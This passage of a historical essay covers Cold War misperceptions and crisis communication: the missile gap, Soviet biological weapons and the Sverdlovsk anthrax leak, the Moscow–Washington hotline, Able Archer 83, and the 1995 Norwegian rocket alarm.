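Supporters of the spiral model can argue that Khrushchev's bluff frightened the Americans into building a force that then frightened Moscow into building its own. Naftali agrees with the first part, saying Khrushchev did not understand that his boasts encouraged the United States to make the balance worse for him. The second part is disputed, since Moscow might have built the same missiles however many the United States had.

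### What talks contributed

Talks did not correct the American estimates and may have delayed their correction. Khrushchev gave the same impression in private conversations with American officials as in his speeches, and the CIA later said that both had influenced its analysts. Eisenhower stopped the U-2 flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because Moscow complained about them and partly because some of his officials hoped to negotiate arms control. He would have learned more from the flights than from anything Khrushchev was then likely to tell him.

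Once Washington knew the truth about the missile gap, it had to decide whether to tell Khrushchev. On 21 October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, described American nuclear superiority in a public speech. The State Department and Kennedy had approved the speech, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*. Gilpatric later recalled that one purpose was to influence Moscow in the dispute over access to Berlin (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric*, 1986).

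Kennedy and his brother Robert had a private channel to Khrushchev, but Naftali found no sign that anyone suggested using it for this. He believes that the public exposure pushed Khrushchev to pressure the United States around the world in 1962, and that this led to the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev had other reasons for sending missiles to Cuba, including protecting its government from an American invasion. A private message might have let him retreat without humiliation, although he might equally have dismissed it as a bluff like his own.

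Diplomacy became more useful after the United States and the Soviet Union both had satellites. In their 1972 arms agreements, they promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of verification, mainly satellites and other remote sensors, and not to deliberately hide weapons from them. These promises protected each government's ability to count the other's launchers without having to trust its word.

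The negotiators still relied largely on American figures for the Soviet forces. According to John Newhouse's *Cold Dawn*, a 1973 history of the talks, a Soviet general asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the civilians on the Soviet side, who were not supposed to know about them. Later, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons, the two governments gave each other lists of their missiles and the missiles' locations, and let inspectors check the lists. A Soviet leader who repeated Khrushchev's boast after that would have contradicted his own government's figures.

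### A ban without inspections

President Richard Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. In April 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. It lets governments keep dangerous microbes for peaceful or protective purposes, such as testing vaccines, so whether a laboratory is breaking the ban can depend on how much it produces and why. The convention has no inspection system. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

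Soviet leaders expanded their programme just as they were joining the ban, as Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in their 2012 history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s that claimed to develop civilian medicines and vaccines. Its scientists tried to create strains of plague and other bacteria that antibiotics could not kill. The defence ministry also had its own institutes, and tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme.

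Some people in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought that the Americans had a secret programme too. Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his 1999 memoir *Biohazard* that he had believed this until he toured former weapons sites in the United States in December 1991. He saw that the American programme had ended, but he wrote that officials in Moscow still wanted a report saying it continued. Alibek left Biopreparat soon afterwards and moved to the United States in 1992.

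The United States had itself encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, wrote in his 2000 article *Polyakov's Run* that the FBI had used double agents to tell Soviet military intelligence that America was secretly keeping a biological weapons programme. It did this at about the time Nixon was giving the weapons up. In a related operation, which David Wise describes in *Cassidy's Run*, an American sergeant pretended to spy for Moscow and passed on misleading research about nerve gas, partly to make Soviet scientists waste time on a weapon the Americans had failed to develop.

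The biological deception could have influenced the Soviet decision to expand, but the timing alone does not show that it did. The leaders had other motives. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, had argued that Soviet biology was falling behind the West, and military money was a way to catch up. The programme also kept growing through the 1980s, long after Soviet intelligence should have noticed that it was finding no American weapons. Alibek's sincerity is weak evidence of what the leaders thought, because telling scientists that the enemy was cheating was a convenient way to get them to do illegal work. The leaders may have believed it themselves or simply wanted the weapons.

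### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals with a military biology laboratory. When American officials asked for an explanation the following March, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The explanation was plausible because livestock in the region did catch anthrax and people can get it by eating infected animals. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at the laboratory. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA consulted, thought the Soviet explanation might be true.

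In 1988, Soviet doctors came to the United States and presented the meat explanation to American scientists, many of whom found it persuasive. Informal contact between experts is supposed to correct misperceptions, but here it made a false account more believable. The visitors could show slides and answer medical questions, while their government controlled the records that would have contradicted them. Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had quietly kept tissue samples that later showed the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

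President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time, acknowledged in May 1992 that the military had been responsible. Meselson then led a team that interviewed survivors and families, and published the results in *Science* in 1994. The team found that on 2 April 1979 most of the victims had been in a narrow zone running from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Animals had died in villages farther along the same line, and weather records showed the wind had blown in that direction that day. The laboratory might have released less than a gram of spores.

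The investigation proved there had been an accident at a military site, but it could not show the size of the whole programme, which defectors revealed.

### The visits and the Trilateral Process

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described an enormous programme. The American and British governments protested privately to Moscow in 1990. Soviet officials denied that they were breaking the convention but agreed to visits, and in January 1991 an American and British team went to four Biopreparat sites.

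David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part, described the visits in *The Trilateral Agreement*, a 2002 essay. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials kept the team out of some laboratories by claiming a quarantine, and argued over access to a chamber built for testing explosions. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said that test chambers were for agricultural research and that milling machines were for grinding salt. The visitors did not believe these explanations, but most of the equipment had some conceivable civilian use.

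After the Soviet Union broke up, Yeltsin admitted that the offensive programme had continued and ordered it to stop. In September 1992, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed on the Trilateral Process. Each side could visit the other's non-military biological sites to clear up suspicions, and the three governments would then negotiate visits to military ones. American and British experts went to Pokrov, east of Moscow, in October 1993 and to Berdsk and Omutninsk in January 1994. Russian experts visited three sites in the United States and one in Britain soon afterwards.

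At Pokrov, Kelly's team saw hardened bunkers and equipment for incubating very large numbers of eggs, which can be used to grow viruses. The Russian hosts said that the plant made animal vaccines, but to the visitors it looked like a factory that Moscow had prepared to make weapons in wartime. The Russians had similar suspicions about a plant in Vigo, Indiana, which the US government had built during the Second World War to make biological weapons and Pfizer had later used to make antibiotics. Russian inspectors could treat what remained there as evidence that America had kept a reserve capacity. Inspectors could not tell from the machinery alone that the American suspicion was right and the Russian one wrong.

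The process stalled over access to military sites. Russia wanted equal access to American and British facilities, including some outside the two countries, and the three governments could not agree on rules. All three had secrets to protect at these sites, an example of the transparency–security trade-off described earlier. Russian officials also resumed minimising the old programme, and some of those responsible for it kept senior positions. The American and British governments had other priorities in Moscow, such as securing Soviet nuclear weapons and supporting Yeltsin, and did not press hard enough to succeed. By 1996 the process had effectively ended, without any visit to the main Russian military institutes at Kirov, Sergiev Posad and Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk).

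### Why one error was easier to correct

An ICBM launcher in 1961 was large and had one purpose. An analyst who found one in satellite photographs knew roughly what it could do, and an analyst who found none in photographs of most of the likely areas had good reason to lower the estimate of how many the Soviet Union had. Satellites also photographed Soviet biological institutes, but a building with fences and ventilation equipment could be either a vaccine laboratory or a weapons laboratory. The same fermenters can grow bacteria for either purpose, much as one AI model can serve both companies and armies.

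The two programmes also differed in size. Building several hundred launchers would have taken years and a great deal of construction, so the United States could expect to notice in time. But a laboratory could keep a dangerous strain in a freezer, and a vaccine factory could later produce weapons from it, so counting existing stocks would not have shown how soon a government could make more.

The incentives to cooperate also differed between the two cases. By 1972, both countries had large missile forces and wanted to limit the other's. Each could let the other's satellites observe its missiles without admitting to anything illegal. For Russian officials in the 1990s, full openness about biological weapons meant confessing to violating a treaty that their predecessors had helped write, and perhaps losing their jobs. Yeltsin's admission did not remove that problem, because he depended on many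 of the same officers to carry out his orders.

In both cases, a well-placed insider told the West much of the truth. The West could check Penkovsky's report on missiles by satellite within months, but it had no equivalent way to check Pasechnik's report on biological weapons. Visitors who went to his old institute to test his account found equipment that fitted it, but their hosts gave another explanation for the equipment.

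## The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet leaders had no quick, private way to communicate. They set up a direct link the following year, and their successors used it in several crises. Governments have since released messages from some of these crises, so historians can compare what the leaders told each other with what was true and what happened next.

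### Letters in the missile crisis

On 22 October, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had secretly put nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the US Navy would stop further weapons from arriving. He and Khrushchev then bargained largely by letter. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October went to the American embassy in Moscow, where staff translated it, encrypted it and sent it in sections. The complete text reached Washington nearly 12 hours after the embassy received it. Communication from the Soviet embassy in Washington was also slow. Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin recalled in his memoirs that a Western Union messenger collected his coded telegrams by bicycle.

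In that letter, Khrushchev suggested that he would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning, before Kennedy had answered, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter, in which Khrushchev also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers wondered whether other Soviet leaders had overruled Khrushchev. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes them as making decisions based on speculation about Moscow's intentions.

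Kennedy replied to the first letter and did not mention Turkey. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, met Dobrynin and told him privately that the missiles in Turkey would be removed within months, as long as Moscow never presented this as part of a deal. Khrushchev accepted on 28 October, again over the radio to save time.

Slow communication explains only some of this. Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, attribute the broadcast of 27 October to the slowness of diplomatic channels. The broadcast made the demand about Turkey public, which made it harder for Kennedy to accept openly. With a direct link, he could also have asked which letter counted. But Khrushchev made the demand because he had decided that he could get more, not because of the delay, and the two governments would have disagreed about the missiles however quickly they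 wrote. The bargain over Turkey required secrecy and an envoy who could speak for the president, and John and Robert Kennedy had both without a hotline. A faster line also would not have prevented deception. Before the crisis, Khrushchev had used private channels to assure Kennedy, falsely, that he would not put such missiles in Cuba.

A less famous episode on 27 October is a better argument for a hotline. An American U-2 flying to the North Pole strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. Khrushchev complained the next day that his forces could easily have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy knew within hours that the pilot was lost, but had no quick way to tell Khrushchev.

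### How the link worked

According to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017), the strategist Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, suggested a hotline to American officials in 1958. Washington formally proposed one in April 1962, but negotiations stalled until the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States proposed it again in December, and the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963. The two governments signed the agreement on 20 June and opened the line on 30 August.

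In the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963; Federation of American Scientists), the United States and the Soviet Union reserved the link for emergencies. Each government promised to keep its own end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither promised to use the link or to be truthful on it.

The hotline was a pair of teletype terminals that sent typed text, not the red telephone of popular culture. Negotiators rejected the original idea of a telephone because a leader might lose his temper, choose his words badly or answer too quickly, and an interpreter might make a mistake. Text gave leaders time to consult advisers before answering. Americans wrote in English and Soviet officials in Russian, so each side could choose its words precisely and leave the translation to the other side's specialists.

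The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier, according to Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace organisation. The terminals encrypted each message with a random tape that operators used only once. This kept outsiders from reading the messages, and neither government had to show the other its secret cipher machines. Operators tested the line every hour. The Americans sent texts that included passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain, and the Soviets sent passages from Chekhov. The Americans avoided *Winnie-the-Pooh* in case Moscow took the bear as a joke about Russia.

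In 1971 the two countries agreed to add satellite circuits, which were less vulnerable than cables and came into service in 1978. In 1984 they agreed to add fax machines. According to Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984), these were much faster than teletype and let leaders send maps and charts. A map could show more clearly than a paragraph where a ship or aircraft had been. Routine notices later went through separate risk-reduction centres.

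### June 1967

In May 1967, Soviet officials gave Egypt a false report that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt sent its army into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. The false belief helped cause a war, but neither Moscow nor Washington used the hotline in the three weeks between the report and the war.

Before Israel attacked Egypt on 5 June 1967, the hotline had carried only tests and New Year's greetings, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*. That morning Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, used it to ask President Johnson to restrain Israel. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, so Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had the line extended to the White House. About an hour after the message arrived, Johnson promised to use American influence to end the fighting (*Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, 1967).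 The two governments exchanged 20 messages in six days.

Egypt claimed that American aircraft had taken part in the attack, and Soviet newspapers repeated the charge. On 6 June, Johnson denied it over the hotline and told Kosygin that "you know where our carriers are". Moscow then asked its ships in the Mediterranean whether they had seen American planes join the fighting. They had not, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. Johnson's denial alone would have given Kosygin little reason to believe him, but Kosygin could check what the carriers were doing without relying on Johnson's word.

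It is less clear that Johnson changed Kosygin's mind. Simon and Simon write that Kosygin had never believed the Egyptian charge. He cited Johnson's assurance when he rejected the charge in a conversation with Egypt's ambassador. Kosygin did not tell Johnson about the Soviet inquiry, so American diplomats kept arguing against a charge that Moscow had privately found to be false.

On 8 June, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Sinai coast, and killed 34 of its crew. American carriers sent aircraft towards the ship. Soviet vessels were watching the carriers, and their crews might have concluded that the United States was entering the war. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that the aircraft were going only to investigate, and asked him to inform others. American officials gave the same explanation to the Soviet embassy in Washington.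 Kosygin replied that he had told Egypt's president, Nasser, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. The next day, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators that this use of the hotline was "the purpose for which it was invented", according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*.

This is the best documented example of the hotline working as intended. Johnson explained a military movement before anyone in Moscow had acted on a wrong explanation of it, and Soviet naval crews could then check whether the aircraft attacked anyone. However, he prevented a possible misperception rather than correcting an existing one, and there is no evidence that Soviet forces would otherwise have responded. His account also omitted that the aircraft had permission to defend the *Liberty*.

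Two days later, Israeli troops were advancing in Syria despite a ceasefire. The times below, in Washington time, come from the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*.

| Sent | From | Main point | Reached Johnson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:48 a.m. | Kosygin | Israel must stop within hours, or Moscow will act, if necessary with force | 9:05 |
| 9:39 | Johnson | Israel seems to be complying; can Moscow contact Syria? | – |
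| 9:44 | Kosygin | Israel is still attacking | 10:05 |
| 10:58 | Johnson | Has Moscow contacted Syria? | – |
| 11:31 | Kosygin | Moscow has contacted Syria | 11:43 |
| 11:58 | Johnson | Hopes for a lasting peace | – |

Kosygin's messages took between 12 and 21 minutes to reach Johnson, including translation. Johnson took longer than that to answer the first two, so the machines were no longer the main cause of delay. Kosygin's second message left Moscow five minutes after Johnson's first reply left Washington, so Kosygin had little time for the reflection that written messages were supposed to encourage.

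Kosygin's first message was a threat. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, CIA director Richard Helms remembered the president's advisers speaking in the lowest voices he had ever heard in such a meeting. McNamara later wrote that Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast to show determination. But Johnson made no threats over the hotline. He assured Kosygin that Israel was about to stop and did not intend to take Damascus.

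That assurance addressed a real Soviet fear, but Kosygin did not accept it at first because he could see that Israel was still fighting. Israel stopped later that day, after American pressure and after capturing the Golan Heights. Johnson's restraint probably helped keep the crisis from growing, though he could also have shown it, more slowly, through an ambassador. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador to Moscow, concludes that the crisis showed how important it was for the president to keep cool.

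Leaders can also exchange messages over a hotline faster than their governments can gather information from other sources. On 10 June, a KGB officer in Washington had instructions to find out over lunch how the Americans would react if Soviet forces intervened. By the time he sat down with an American official, the leaders had already exchanged most of their messages.

American leaders also used the hotline to apply pressure. During the India–Pakistan war of 1971, Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, helped draft a hotline message to Moscow. He later wrote that its purpose was "to keep up the pressure".

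### October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who had met twice and got on well, exchanged 30 messages that month. Only eight went by hotline, because their ordinary diplomatic channels were by then faster. Five of the eight were sent on 23 October and three on 26 and 27 October.

The hotline messages of 23 October concerned a ceasefire that Washington and Moscow had negotiated. Israel was still fighting and had nearly surrounded an Egyptian army. Brezhnev complained about this and hinted that the Americans were involved. Nixon replied that he had demanded an immediate halt and would not let the settlement fail. This seems to have reassured Brezhnev at first, but not after the fighting continued and Nixon wrongly told him, in a letter sent outside the hotline, that it had stopped.

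On the evening of 24 October, Brezhnev proposed that the two countries send troops together to enforce the ceasefire. If the United States would not take part, he wrote, the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone. He sent the message through the Soviet embassy, and the leaders exchanged no hotline messages that day. American intelligence had noticed that Soviet airborne divisions were on alert. Kissinger, by then secretary of state, met other senior officials late that night, without Nixon, and they raised the readiness of American forces worldwide, including nuclear forces, to DEFCON 3. Brezhnev waited about eight hours for a reply.

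The officials treated Brezhnev's proposal as a threat. Simon and Simon, who rely partly on the memoirs of Soviet diplomats, argue that Brezhnev still trusted Nixon enough to expect a friendlier reading and was surprised by the alert. If so, the two governments misread each other for reasons other than delay or mistranslation. Brezhnev's sentence could be read as either a plea for help or an ultimatum, and sending it by hotline would not have made it clearer. The Americans could have asked him what he meant before ordering the alert, but if he was preparing to send troops, asking would have delayed their response.

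Brezhnev used the hotline again on 26 October to say that the alert had surprised him and to ask Nixon to keep his promises. Nixon replied twice on 27 October, first promising to keep working for a full ceasefire and then reporting that Israel had let supplies reach the trapped army. This news was useful, but the most dangerous moment had passed before either man discussed the alert on the hotline.

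### Cuba and Afghanistan, 1979

In the summer of 1979, American officials announced that they had found a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba, and many Americans assumed that it had arrived recently. President Carter raised the matter over the hotline. The Wilson Center's *CPSU CC Politburo Decision with Brezhnev-Carter Hotline Correspondence* (1979) records the Soviet leadership's approval of Brezhnev's reply of 27 September, in which he said that the unit was a training centre that had been there for 17 years. After searching their own files, American officials came to accept that he was right about how long it had been there, but they continued to reject his description of it as a training centre. Brezhnev had corrected one false belief, even though the Americans had good reason to doubt his message.

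On 25 December 1979, Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan. They killed its communist leader, Hafizullah Amin, in what the State Department describes as a planned political and military takeover. On 28 December, Carter used the hotline to demand that they withdraw, and Brezhnev replied early the next day, according to UPI (1979). The Wilson Center's *Excerpt from Minutes No 177 of the CC CPSU Politburo meeting* (1979) shows that the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's top committee, had approved the reply. Brezhnev told Carter that the troops had gone in at the request of the Afghan leadership, under the article of the United Nations Charter that permits self-defence.

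This was false. Afghan leaders, including Amin, had asked for Soviet troops several times that year, but Soviet forces killed Amin and installed a rival. Soviet officials had given the American ambassador the same explanation on 27 December, and Carter (1979) had already rejected it in the message that Brezhnev was answering. Carter warned in that message that the invasion threatened peace and could permanently change relations between the two countries. He later called it the toughest message of his presidency. Neither man persuaded the other, and Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan for nine years.

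### How much credit the hotline deserves

A 2025 article by RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, counts about 18 uses of the hotline during the Cold War and suggests that it helped keep several regional wars from becoming global ones. Simon and Simon count only 11 known episodes, and most of the messages remain unavailable. The RTÉ article also wrongly says that Israel sank the *Liberty*. More importantly, regional wars usually stay regional, so leaders' use of a hotline during one does not show that the hotline contained it.

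Miller makes a more careful case, pointing out that a hotline only carries messages and that leaders can use it to threaten or lie. He still considers it worth having, because it might help them prevent, limit or end a nuclear war. Schelling thought that limiting or ending a war might be the most important uses. Even governments that had gone to war by mistake would need a way to agree on a ceasefire.

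Other scholars think the hotline's value is mainly symbolic. Kissinger wrote that ordinary diplomatic communications had become faster by 1971, yet leaders kept using the line. Robert Jervis thought that sending a message by hotline added emphasis. Simon and Simon (2020) go further and argue that a leader who chooses this private channel invites the other to act for a while as if they trusted each other. They expect this to work only if both leaders see the situation as a crisis, keep their messages private and do not already have a trusting relationship. As evidence, they note that Kosygin accused and threatened Johnson in a letter of 27 May 1967, but wrote by hotline on 5 June about the shared duty of great powers to stop the war.

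However, in their 2017 article, Simon and Simon describe the message of 5 June very differently, as vague and lacking urgency, and suspect that the Soviet leadership had prepared it before the war to buy time for its Arab allies. If that is correct, Kosygin used friendly words to mislead Johnson. The Soviet records needed to settle the question may not exist. Simon and Simon also acknowledge that their 2020 article examines only two crises, both of which ended peacefully.

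Even if leaders see the hotline as a symbol of trust, a hostile leader can use it as easily as a peaceful one, as Brezhnev's message about Afghanistan showed. By choosing the hotline, a leader can signal to the other side that he considers the matter urgent, but this does little to show that he is telling the truth.

Miller's argument is harder to test. He compares the hotline to insurance, which can be worth buying even if the holder never makes a claim. But to serve as insurance, the hotline would have to keep working in the wars Schelling worried about. Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist who studied the hotline in 1991, concluded that it would probably not survive a nuclear exchange and urged the two governments to build a better one.

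## Able Archer 83, launch notification and the 1995 rocket alarm

In November 1983, NATO practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons, and some Soviet forces went on alert. American officials later disagreed about whether Moscow had feared a real attack. In 1987 and 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up offices to warn each other of missile tests, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. In January 1995, Russian radar crews reported a research rocket as a possible missile because Norway's advance warning to Russia had never reached them.

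### The exercise and the search for signs of war

Soviet leaders had reasons to be nervous in 1983. President Reagan had announced a programme to build missile defences, and the United States was about to put new nuclear missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. That month, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the East German security chief that Soviet forces had been convinced the airliner was a spy plane.

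The NATO exercise Able Archer 83 ran from 7 to 11 November. Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* describes a script in which Soviet troops had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and then attacked West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO responded with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe and, when these did not stop the advance, launched an all-out attack. Headquarters staff practised making the decisions and sending the messages, but no armies acted out the battles. The White House kept Reagan, Vice President Bush and the heads of the armed services out of the exercise to make clear to Moscow that it was only a rehearsal.

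Soviet-bloc intelligence services were then developing a programme to detect preparations for a surprise attack. It was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Senior Soviet commanders had lived through the German invasion of 1941 and did not want to miss the signs again. In February 1983, the KGB sent some of its foreign stations a list of things to look for. Lists from the period include unusually full car parks at government buildings, large blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums closing to move their collections to safety.

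A long list of warning signs will produce reports even in peacetime. The final list, which the services did not settle until 1986, had 292 items. If each had a 1% chance of appearing on any given day for an innocent reason, officers would see about three signs on an average day and at least one on 95% of days. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that KGB stations had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. An official in Moscow could read many such reports without knowing that the writers doubted them.

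It is less clear whether anyone in Moscow relied on them. According to Miles, RYAN in 1983 was mainly a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence. A month before the exercise, Kryuchkov told his East German colleagues that the project's leaders had not yet made the fundamental decisions. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, considered RYAN a "burdensome waste of time".

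### What Soviet forces did

During Able Archer 83, Soviet air bases in East Germany and Poland became more active, as did some missile sites. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, which summarises an American intelligence review, describes a higher state of alert throughout the Soviet forces and a suspension of air traffic.

Miles describes a milder alert, in which some missile units raised their alert level and practised launches but never came near the level required for war. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, then second in command of the General Staff, said there was no general alert. Officers in the missile bunkers heard that the danger was greater because of the national holiday on 7 November, not because of NATO. Miles also says the alert ended on 9 November, the day NATO's script moved to nuclear weapons. If Soviet commanders had expected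 an attack disguised as an exercise, they would have had the most reason to stay on alert that day. The Week says the alert ended when the exercise did, which would fit better with the view that the Soviet Union feared an attack.

Leonard Perroots, an American general responsible for air force intelligence in Europe, saw the Soviet activity and advised against raising the readiness of American forces in response. He later became convinced that the two sides had narrowly avoided war. If he was right, a matching American alert could have convinced Soviet officers that the exercise was cover for an attack.

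### The dispute over the war scare

American intelligence agencies at first thought Moscow was exaggerating its fear. In a December 1983 analysis quoted by the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, the CIA said that the Soviet government was "playing up the 'war danger'" and did not expect a military confrontation soon. All the agencies reached a similar conclusion in a joint estimate in May 1984.

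In January 1989, just before he retired, Perroots wrote a letter of complaint that led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an outside panel that advises the White House, to investigate. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. In its February 1990 report, it concluded that some important Soviet leaders had genuinely believed that the United States was seeking a decisive military advantage, which might lead it to attack. It said that Washington "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". When the report became public, the National Security Archive (2015) said it showed that the war scare was real.

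The board was more cautious about the exercise itself. It wrote that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that Able Archer was cover for an attack, but that it was hard to judge how concerned they were.

Miles argues that almost all the evidence for a scare over the exercise goes back to Gordievsky. Gordievsky remembered an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, and took it to mean that Moscow feared the countdown to war had begun. Nobody has found the telegram. KGB officers serving in Washington at the time did not remember receiving one like it, and Gordievsky later said that the exercise was "not a cause of urgent concern".

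Records from the Soviet Union's allies suggest they understood what NATO was doing. An East German military report described much of the exercise's script in advance and said the script did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no preparations for war. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave the exercise little more than a page. A Soviet general, Geli Batenin, recalled that his side listened to the hourly test signals on NATO's nuclear communications and thought it would recognise a real order to launch. The Politburo met on 15 November, four days after the exercise ended, and discussed domestic matters.

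This evidence has gaps too. The KGB's archives remain mostly closed, and allied governments may not have known what the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was thinking while he was ill. Retired Soviet officers may have been reluctant to admit that they had panicked. But the board interviewed Western officials, who could only report what they believed about Moscow. The open records make it unlikely that Soviet leaders expected an attack that week, but they support the board's more general point that those leaders feared falling behind. In 1981 Andropov had told the East German security chief that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He believed they wanted enough superiority to checkmate the Soviet Union without fighting.

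If Miles is right, the larger misperception may have been American. Some officials in Washington came to believe that they had nearly frightened Moscow into a nuclear war, when the Soviets already knew from spies and intercepted signals that Able Archer was only an exercise.

### Why nobody called

Neither the American nor the Soviet leader is known to have used the hotline during Able Archer 83. Soviet leaders would have had nothing to ask if they were not afraid, and they might have decided not to call even if they suspected a surprise attack.

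If Soviet leaders had called to ask, the answer would have told them little, because an American president would have denied planning an attack whether or not he was planning one. A call could also have made things worse. An attacker would have learned that the surprise had failed and might have struck sooner. He might also have learned how the Soviet Union had discovered his plans. Putting Soviet forces on alert protected them without requiring anyone to trust the Americans.

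Washington, for its part, did not know about the Soviets' fear during the exercise, so could not calm it. On 18 November, a week after Able Archer ended and any danger from it had passed, Reagan noted in his diary that the Soviets had a paranoid fear of attack and that Washington should assure them nobody was planning one.

These difficulties are smaller if a government explains what it will do before the other side becomes suspicious. A frightened leader then does not have to ask for an explanation, and the other side has time to compare it with other evidence.

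### The risk reduction centres

Before Able Archer, a group led by the US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had already proposed centres where Americans and Soviets would watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) write in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* that the crises of 1983 strengthened the case. The shooting down of the Korean airliner probably strengthened it more than Able Archer, which the public first heard about in 1988.

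Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 that their experts should discuss the idea. Their foreign ministers signed the agreement in Washington on 15 September 1987, and the American centre opened on 1 April 1988. Nunn and Warner's group had wanted a more ambitious plan, in which officials would use the centres to discuss nuclear doctrine and to keep in close contact if terrorists got hold of a bomb. CIA reports from the talks show that the American delegation suggested several broader uses, including notices of military exercises, and that the Soviet delegation insisted on limiting the centres to nuclear matters, though some American commentators blamed the Reagan administration for narrowing the plan. Because of that limit, the centres would not have been obliged to send a notice about Able Archer.

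On 31 May 1988, the two governments agreed to use the centres to announce launches of their long-range ballistic missiles. Before the US Air Force tests a missile from California, for example, the American centre must give Moscow at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down. The notice is valid for four days, so a short delay for bad weather doesn't require a new one.

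The centre writes this notice on a form whose layout the two governments have already agreed, and no minister has to approve the wording. An officer is always on duty at the other end to receive it. According to the State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*, the American centre runs three eight-hour shifts a day, each with an officer who reads Russian, and has written instructions for handling each kind of message. The officer translates an incoming notice and sends it to the agencies that need it. The Soviet Union put its centre in the Ministry of Defence, which also ran the radars that would detect an American missile.

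The radar crew does not have to trust the notice completely, because it can compare it with what appears on the screen. The crew would expect a single missile to leave California on the announced day and head for the announced part of the Pacific, so the notice could not disguise fifty missiles heading for Moscow. A hostile government therefore gains little by announcing a false test, and a peaceful one reveals only details that the other side's sensors would soon detect anyway. This makes a launch notice much easier to believe than a general promise not to attack.

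### The Norwegian rocket

The launch notification system had a gap in 1995 because the 1988 agreement covered only American and Soviet long-range missiles. It did not require Norway to announce scientific rockets, though Norway did so voluntarily through a separate channel.

On 14 December 1994, Norway's foreign ministry sent notice to the countries concerned, including Russia, that Norway would launch a rocket to study the northern lights. The rocket would reach an altitude of 908 miles. Kolbjørn Adolfsen, a Norwegian scientist involved, said it was the first of its kind to fly so high (quoted in McKevitt, 2026, *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'*). According to one Russian newspaper account, the notice gave the launch site but not the time, which depended on the weather.

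Norway sent notice of the launch as it was supposed to, and the Russian Foreign Ministry received it, but it never reached the officers who ran the early-warning radars. Communication failed between two Russian ministries, for reasons that Gottemoeller and Zhukov say are still unknown.

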